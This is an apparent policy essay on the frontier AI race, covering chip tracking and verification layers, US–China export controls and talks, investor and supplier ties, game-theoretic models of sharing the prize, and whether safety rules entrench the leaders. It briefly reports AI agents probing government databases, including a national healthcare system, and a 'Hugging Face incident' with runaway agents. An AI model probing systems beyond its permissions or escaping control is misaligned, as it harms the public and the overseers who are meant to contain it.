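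Chip tracking could find chips that have gone missing. A server sends a chip a coded message, and the chip returns a signature that only it can produce. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within ten milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Smugglers could disconnect the chip, but the missing reply would be a reason to investigate. Tracking does not show what a chip is computing, and it won't help with Chinese-made chips unless China agrees to include it in them.

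Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips and compare the total with sales records. To learn what the chips had been used for, they would need something like the scheme in Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory, and the developer would keep records showing how it trained that model. Inspectors could check the records against the snapshots, for instance by repeating part of the training. It would be hard to do this without learning the developer's methods.

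Whistleblowers can reveal what no instrument can detect, such as an instruction to describe capability research as safety work. California's SB 53 protects some AI employees who report serious dangers, and private interviews like those METR has proposed would give staff another way to speak. Whistleblowers are much less dependable in a country that punishes them severely, though an engineer who has moved abroad may still talk.

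| Method | What it could show | What it would miss | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power monitoring | Large data centres and whether they are running | What the chips are doing; many small sites | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden projects and false descriptions | Anything staff do not know or dare not report | Usable now, but unreliable under repression |
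| Counting chips on site | Undeclared or missing chips | Chips at secret sites | Usable now, with the host's consent |
| Chip location checks | Whether a chip is near where it should be | What it is computing | Partly ready, and only on suitable chips |
| Secure records of training | Whether a run followed the rules | Runs on unmonitored chips | Needs building and testing |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states could eventually check compliance through six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features in the chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people, including whistleblowers. To cheat, a state would have to defeat several layers at once. But engineers had not yet built many of the necessary devices or tested them against determined attackers.

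Governments could therefore start with declarations of large data centres, site visits and chip counts. These measures would probably expose a huge secret training programme. But they could not enforce a rule like Amodei's waiting period, because a developer could break it by using declared chips to run a new model on work the rule forbids.

### Would Chinese developers overtake?

Critics of American limits fear that Chinese developers would keep going. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei has said that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Two successive 90-day waits could cut that lead by up to 180 days, enough to erase a six-month lead or halve a 12-month one.

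The real loss would probably be smaller, because other work continues during a wait. In the earlier example, two 90-day waits delay the second model by only 90 days, though the delay grows to 146 days by the fourth model.

These calculations treat the Chinese developers' speed as fixed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that their speed depends heavily on American progress. It puts Chinese developers about six or seven months behind American companies, in line with Epoch AI's seven-month average, but estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow those companies closely.

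ChinaTalk compares Chinese AI developers to a cyclist who rides just behind the leader, out of the wind. They can train on the answers of American models (a practice called distillation), adopt methods that American companies have already proved, buy similar training data more cheaply, or benefit from stolen secrets. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would gain less from following them.

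How much the American lead shrinks depends on the kind of slowdown. If American developers kept finished models off the market for six more months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from. According to ChinaTalk, the true gap would probably last and might widen. Limits on computing power, or on the use of AI in research, would erase a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

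Amodei's 90-day wait is one of the limits on research. During the wait, a company could sell its new model but could not use it to build the next one, while Chinese companies could learn from the model on sale. Delaying the release as well would deny them that advantage, but it would cost American companies more revenue.

Cutting computing power also slows progress less than one might expect, because each step in capability takes several times as much computation as the last. If a step needs four times as much, a developer that gives up half its computing power falls half a step behind. China is short of advanced chips, so its developers would struggle to take advantage of an American slowdown. Mowshowitz goes further than Amodei and thinks the American lead is even larger at advancing the frontier, which is harder than catching up with it.

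This reply's weakness is that it describes a follower that depends on the leader. A Chinese developer with a model good enough to speed up its own research would depend less on the leader. If it kept improving that model while American companies waited, it could close the gap faster than past figures suggest. The reply is therefore convincing for one or two waits while models still need a lot of human help, but less so for a long series of waits during full self-improvement.

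### Export controls and negotiation

Amodei proposes slowing Chinese developers as well. The National quotes him as wanting "the best of both worlds" by combining domestic regulation with strong controls on chips and chip-making equipment. He also wants to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, protect model weights and algorithmic secrets, and crack down on distillation.

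He wants Congress to pass three bills. The Match Act concerns chip-making equipment, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over sales of advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to include a way to verify their location. Fears that Nvidia's best chips had already reached Beijing had renewed interest in the bills.

Export controls protect a lead only if the leader also secures its models, since a rival that stole the weights would gain months of work at once. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. A developer that pauses to do this kind of security work may preserve more of its lead than it loses by pausing.

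Export controls gain time but don't commit China to anything. They also give China a reason to build its own chips, which American trackers would not cover. Negotiation could in principle slow both sides equally. Amodei wants to pursue coordination with China while keeping the export controls, and he applauds the White House for setting up a hotline with Beijing for reporting incidents.

On 25 September, after President Trump met President Xi, the United States announced the hotline and talks that it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November, but by early December the talks were not known to have produced any limit on training or right of inspection. A hotline could still have helped in an emergency like the Hugging Face incident, when a quick explanation might keep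 one government from mistaking runaway agents for a deliberate attack.

Britain, which is due to chair the G20 in 2027, has proposed a compact on AI among the group's members, which include the United States, China and the European Union. A wider agreement would make it harder for a developer to move a forbidden training run to a country outside it. But the G20's declarations aren't legally binding, and Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, isn't a member. The G20 also has no inspectors, so another body would have to check compliance. No such compact is known to be in force.

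Any inspections would also have to be mutual. China is unlikely to open its data centres unless American companies open theirs. Anthropic still withholds its models' architecture even from six evaluators it chose itself.

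## Which imbalances of power drive the race, and what would remove them?

Inspections and fines discourage rushing, but developers will keep looking for ways around them as long as winning is worth much more than losing. Part of the pressure to win comes from imbalances of power, in which some parties can set the terms of the race and others have to accept them. The leading developers have power over those behind them, and investors, cloud companies and chip makers have power over the developers. Developers, in turn, have power over the public, which shares the danger without having a say in it.

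### Leaders and followers

David Sacks told Amodei and Altman "You guys are the frontier" in a September post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly by any reasonable measure, including market share, revenue growth and capability. He also wrote that both companies claim their lead is widening because their models now help build the next ones.

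By other estimates, the followers are much closer. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, told the site that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats".

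A follower can stay the same number of months behind the leader but fall further behind in capability when progress speeds up. At the usual rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a four-month lag is a gap of about 5 points. At the faster rate between April and November 2026, it is a gap of more than 7 points.

Scholars disagree about whether a few companies will keep dominating the AI industry. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) found that several layers of the industry are highly concentrated, and they want rules set in advance because antitrust cases come too late. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject the comparison with railways, which cost a lot to build and little to run, and with social media, which improve as more people join. If they are right, new rivals can keep entering the market. That would benefit customers but would not make the race less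 intense.

### Developers and the companies behind them

A frontier developer needs chips, data centres and money, and often gets more than one of these from the same company. In November 2025, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. Microsoft and Nvidia together agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, so the suppliers were helping their customer pay for what it bought from them.

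AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, has rights to its intellectual property until 2032, and gets a share of its revenue until 2030. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026.

Investors can use a developer's dependence on their money to change how it is run. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and anything above the cap was to go to the non-profit that controlled the company. In 2025 a group led by SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured in October, and its investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on their returns.

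Long contracts for computing power also make it expensive to pause. If Anthropic's commitments of $895 billion fell due evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year, which is more than its annual revenue at the November rate. During a three-month pause, it would still owe about $22 billion. The suppliers depend on the developers too, since a company that has built data centres for Anthropic needs it to keep paying. But this mutual dependence gives both sides a reason to want faster growth.

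Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November added public shareholders to the groups with an interest in growth. Before the listing, The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reported that it was likely to value the company at more than $2 trillion, about 25 times its annual revenue. Anyone who buys shares at that price is paying mostly for future sales.

Anthropic's share price rose on the day it announced its six-week delay, but shareholders might react differently to a delay of a year. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. This allows them to slow down but doesn't oblige them to. Industry insiders say in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

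### Developers and the public

People outside the companies can't see many of the risks that developers take. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) relays a report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but the people who will rely on those standards learned of it only when Anthropic chose to announce it.

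The public cannot refuse the risks either. AI Central reports that OpenAI's agents spent months probing government databases, including Australia's national healthcare system. Australian patients had no way to opt out of that risk, even if they had never used ChatGPT.

Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, puts the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These are personal judgements, and employees who speak out may be more worried than those who stay silent. Employees who think the risk is too high can at least resign.

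The two-developer game leaves out the public. When both developers rush, the extra risk adds 30 to their combined expected loss. If the same catastrophe would cause everyone else a loss of 10,000, rushing adds 3,000 to the public's expected loss, and neither developer has any reason to count it. A deal that suits both developers could therefore be far too risky for everyone else.

### Why a closer race is not a safer one

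*Racing to the Precipice* models a race in which the leader takes more care when it is further ahead, so helping the followers catch up could make the race more dangerous. If each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, a leader that is 0.6 ahead on a capability scale from 0 to 1 runs a 40% risk of disaster, while a leader that is only 0.1 ahead runs a 90% risk.

The economist Li Gan reaches a similar result with a different model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Several equal companies each decide how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. A company that goes faster has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but it leaves less time for safety research. The modelled risk of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four.

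An extra rival makes things worse in two ways. Each company bears a smaller share of the danger its own speed creates, and it has one more competitor to take the prize from.

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and fitted other parts of the model to it, so his percentages are not forecasts. He also assumes that extra companies do not add danger merely by existing. If they do, the total risk rises with the number of companies in the cases he calculated, even though each company may race less hard.

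These models seem to support the case for a single company with a secure lead. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the Chicago economists, makes a less extreme proposal in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. She suggests policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities.

But a secure leader would have enormous power. It could raise prices, decide who may use the best models, and ignore critics who have no comparable developer to turn to. If it misjudged a danger, no rival of similar ability could point out the mistake. OpenAI argued on 30 November that competition gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power, and said that it wants many companies to succeed. The argument is sound, though OpenAI has an interest in making it.

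No developer has a secure lead now, and companies rush because they are trying to get one. The more secure the lead would be, the more reason they have to compete for it. In the two-developer game, doubling the prize from 100 to 200 raises the gain from rushing from 9 to 25.5, because the extra winnings double while the expected loss from the extra risk stays the same. Once the prize falls below about 45, a developer no longer gains by rushing.

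The risk in Gan's model also depends heavily on the size of the prize. At first the prize is worth three times as much as each company would be worth without it. When Gan makes the two values equal, the risk falls from 75% to 49%, even though there are still three companies and they are still level. Competition for the prize accounts for an average of 65% of the extra danger from racing when he starts from a 75% risk, but only 44% when he starts from a 25% risk.

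The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a larger advantage for the winner leaves less room for any agreement that both sides would rationally accept. Politicians have been talking up that advantage, and the newspaper quotes Trump's remark, "Whoever wins AI, wins." A country or company that believes this has little reason to stop.

### Paying the loser

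Rivals could shrink the advantage of winning by agreeing to share the prize. Suppose that the winner in the two-developer game has to hand the loser a share *w*. A developer that rushes alone still wins 80% of the time and faces a 20% risk of catastrophe. It now keeps 100(1 − *w*) when it wins and receives 100*w* when it loses. On average it gets:

0.8 × [0.8 × 100(1 − *w*) + 0.2 × 100*w*] − 0.2 × 50 = 54 − 48*w*

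Two careful developers still get 45 each, because each is as likely to receive the payment as to make it. When *w* is above 18.75%, a developer does better by being careful whatever its rival does. If the rival is careful, rushing gets it 54 − 48*w*, which is less than 45. If the rival rushes, being careful gets it 6 + 48*w*, which is more than the 15 it would get by rushing too.

| Share handed to the loser | Rushes alone | Both careful | Careful while rival rushes | Both rush |
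|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54 | 45 | 6 | 15 |
| 10% | 49.2 | 45 | 10.8 | 15 |
| 20% | 44.4 | 45 | 15.6 | 15 |
| 50% | 30 | 45 | 30 | 15 |

At 20%, a developer does better by being careful whatever it expects its rival to do. It doesn't have to trust the rival's promise to take precautions, and nobody has to inspect those precautions.

A developer has to trust its rival to pay. If the developers see only a 50% chance that the winner will hand over the money, the promised share has to exceed 37.5% of the prize. If they put the chance below 37.5%, even a promise to split the prize equally is not enough. The promise could be hard to enforce, because a company that had just built the world's most powerful AI would have excellent lawyers and perhaps little fear of a court.

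Rivals could get around this by exchanging shares before anyone has won. If OpenAI and Anthropic each owned 19% of the other, the loser would already own part of the winner. Microsoft, which trains its own models, would also gain if OpenAI won, through its 27% stake.

American competition law makes both versions difficult. In *Citizen Publishing v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, for pooling their profits, partly because this reduced their incentive to compete. Reducing that incentive is the purpose of sharing the AI prize. Congress exempted some newspapers the following year and could also exempt AI developers, but they would have to persuade it first.

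The runner-up may need a larger share when the companies are about to deploy. In Tan's model, neither player can make the rival's system safer by waiting, so he asks what share would stop them from deploying before deployment benefited them jointly. If deploying costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and each player would lose 50 in a catastrophe, the runner-up has to receive a third of the prize. If each would lose 500, the runner-up has to receive nearly 48%. A contract with a fixed percentage could therefore be too weak if the danger grew.

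Tan wants to combine sharing with verification. Early in the race he models, reliable monitoring eases the pressure on a leader, who can see that nobody is about to overtake it. Near the end, monitoring can have the opposite effect, because a follower that sees its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. A guaranteed share gives the follower less reason to do so.

Some of the prize may also be impossible to share. If half its value lies in influence over governments or in military power, a payment can only come from the other half. The loser would then need about 37.5% of the money to receive 18.75% of the prize's total value. And if any company that entered the race could claim a loser's share, the payments might attract more companies, which would increase the danger in Gan's model.

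### Giving the windfall to everyone

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that developers promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits from AI for the benefit of humanity. The promise would cost almost nothing while profits stayed ordinary, which makes it easier to sign before anyone knows who will win.

Tan treats the windfall clause as a way to pay the rival, but paying the public does much less to slow the race. In the two-developer game, the winner would have to give away about 55% of the prize before being careful became the better choice. A payment of 20 to the rival narrows the gap between winning and losing by 40, because the winner has 20 less and the rival has 20 more, while a payment of 20 to the public narrows it by only 20. Paying the rival also gives it something to lose in a catastrophe.

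The clause is more useful against the imbalance between developers and the public, since people who bear the risk would at least share the gains. But they would still have no say in how much risk to accept, and the money would help no one if the catastrophe happened. No frontier developer is known to have signed such a clause. The closest thing to one was OpenAI's old limit on returns, which the company dropped because it needed capital.

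Developers could also share knowledge instead of money. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every company immediately publishes its discoveries about capabilities. Nobody can get ahead, so companies gain nothing by moving faster. In his calculations, they then cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to less than 0.1%, the same level they would choose under a common rule.

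That is much more than publishing a finished model's weights. Gan notes that real releases come late, that companies keep some of their research private, and that foreign rivals can read whatever is published. Even a short delay gives the publisher a head start. His result explains why openness might calm a race, but publishing every dangerous discovery because of it would be reckless.

### Stopping to help a rival

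In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It suggested that this might apply when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

If OpenAI kept this promise, the race would have one fewer developer, and the leader would have more time and staff for safety. The leader would also become more powerful, and the charter does not say how the public would control it.

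The promise may not mean much now. OpenAI did not mention it in its statement of 30 November, and wrote instead that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally". OpenAI is not known to have invoked the promise, and would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough and safe enough to qualify. The two leading developers were also level in November, so each could expect the other to assist.

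OpenAI has promised suppliers about $750 billion. A non-profit laboratory could close its project and lend its researchers to a rival, but a company with such commitments would need its creditors and investors to agree. The imbalance of power between developers and their backers therefore makes this remedy for the race harder to carry out.

If OpenAI stopped but its rivals did not, it might not achieve much. When one of the three companies in Gan's model almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three.

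### Public projects and public computers

Governments could build advanced AI together, as European countries did with particle accelerators at CERN. The members would share the costs, technology and profits, so none of them would gain by beating the others. Citizens of member countries would have some influence through their governments, although citizens of other countries would have none.

The countries with the most to give up would have to join the project, and the Baruch Plan of 1946 shows how hard that is. The United States offered to place dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but it would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. Neither would accept the other's sequence, and the plan failed. The United States and China could easily have the same argument about AI, over whether American export controls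 should end before or after international controls are working. If private developers carried on outside the project, it would also be just one more competitor.

A single country could start a smaller project. UChicago News reports that the Chicago economists see merit in a government-sponsored project designed for safety rather than speed, because it could offer a safer path and encourage private companies to be more careful. It adds that Switzerland is pursuing a similar approach. Swiss public institutions released an open model called Apertus in 2025, but it was well behind the frontier, and a project that far behind puts little pressure on the leading developers. One close to the frontier would put more pressure on them, but it would have to keep prioritizing safety despite its own government's wish to win.

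Public computing capacity is a less ambitious remedy. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but the plan depends on funding from the legislature. Universities could use such a cluster to test developers' claims without asking a cloud company for a discount, which would make the public less dependent on what developers choose to reveal.

A public cluster worth $10 billion would not free the leading developers from their suppliers, because it would equal only about 1% of Anthropic's computing commitments. If the government gave that capacity to trailing developers, more of them might reach the frontier and make the race more dangerous.

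Public money is better spent on safety research, which can make a race less dangerous. It can't remove the reward for winning, though, and part of the safety benefit would be lost. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if companies kept to their old pace. But they speed up because the danger is lower, so the risk falls only to 66%. Fudenberg and Koh likewise found that racing can persist even when safety research advances at almost the maximum speed of AI progress.

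### Cutting the ties between suppliers and developers

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, would rather break up the business ties behind the race. Its *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests that governments could bar chip designers from investing in AI developers, bar big technology companies from owning energy companies and data centres, and scrutinise partnerships as well as mergers more closely.

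A ban on investment by suppliers would end one way of financing the race. A chip maker that invests $10 billion in a developer can get much of the money back when the developer buys its chips, and it keeps the shares. An ordinary investor doesn't get this revenue, so it may question more closely whether the developer needs another data centre. But if other investors replaced all the money, the ban would change who owned the developers without slowing them down.

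It might even remove a source of restraint. In the two-developer game, the companies together get 90 if both are careful, 60 if one rushes and 30 if both do. An investor that owned half of each would want both to be careful, while an investor in only one would want it to rush. An investor with stakes in several rivals could in theory use its influence to slow the race, but also to raise prices. A chip supplier is also a poor candidate for slowing the race, because it earns more when every developer buys more chips.

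The best argument for separating suppliers from developers is that it limits concentrated power. A cloud company that owns part of one developer can favour it over the others when chips are short. Regulators will find it easier to prevent this favouritism with a clear rule than to prove it afterwards.

### Would safety rules entrench the leaders?

Rules entrench leading firms when newcomers and smaller rivals find them harder to meet. Critics of the developers' campaign say entrenchment is its real purpose. Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's five principles as regulatory capture. In a post quoted by VandeHei and Allen, he wrote, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," especially when they sell a single family of models. He said the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

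Fixed costs favour large companies. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.25% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the November rate. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the same contract would cost 40% of revenue. A smaller developer could no doubt find a cheaper evaluator, but it could not reduce the cost in proportion to its revenue.

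The American Conservative also questions the evaluators' independence. It says that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how close the company's models are to a danger threshold. But a small rival could reasonably object if the law required it to give access to an evaluator with these connections and didn't let it choose another.

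Hanley and Rao object to giving AI developers an antitrust exemption and call the request for one a ruse, but they do not oppose safety talks between developers. Their essay proposes a way to structure the talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Public supervision of the talks would answer their objection better than a promise of good intentions.

AI Central notes that open-weight developers lack the compliance systems that the largest companies have. Money would not solve all their difficulties. The White House Accord calls on companies to monitor their models in use, but the maker of an open-weight model can't watch or take back a copy running on someone else's computer. A law that made this monitoring a duty for all developers could effectively ban open-weight models.

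Such a ban would suit the leaders because open-weight models often cost customers less, which limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge. Von Thun told Tom's Hardware that many of the industry's safety concerns are sincere, but the companies also face cheaper rivals just as they are asking the public to buy their shares.

Lawmakers can answer much of Sacks's objection with a revenue threshold. A business that adapts a small model for its own use would fall far below the $500 million at which the heaviest duties begin in California and New York. But a fixed threshold can give a company just below it a reason to stop growing or to split in two. Duties that increase in steps would reduce that incentive.

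However, small companies can also make unsafe models. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous however little its developer earns. VandeHei and Allen note in reply to Sacks that safety advocates have long warned about small models that anyone can download and customise until few safeguards remain. A revenue threshold protects small developers, but it also exempts some of the models these advocates worry about.

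The law could deal with this by requiring tests according to a model's capabilities and setting the fees according to what its developer can afford. For example, a government laboratory could test every model above a certain capability, charging the largest developers the full cost and testing the others' models for free. A small developer would still have to hold back a model that failed, but the cost of testing would not bankrupt it.

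The entrenchment objection is also much weaker against limits on speed than against audits and paperwork. A waiting period that applies to every company leaves the gaps between them unchanged, as in the earlier 90-day example. A speed limit that applied only to the most capable models would hold back OpenAI and Anthropic while the followers caught up, so it would not entrench the leaders. It would also put more companies at the front, so the limit would have to cover each one as it caught up.
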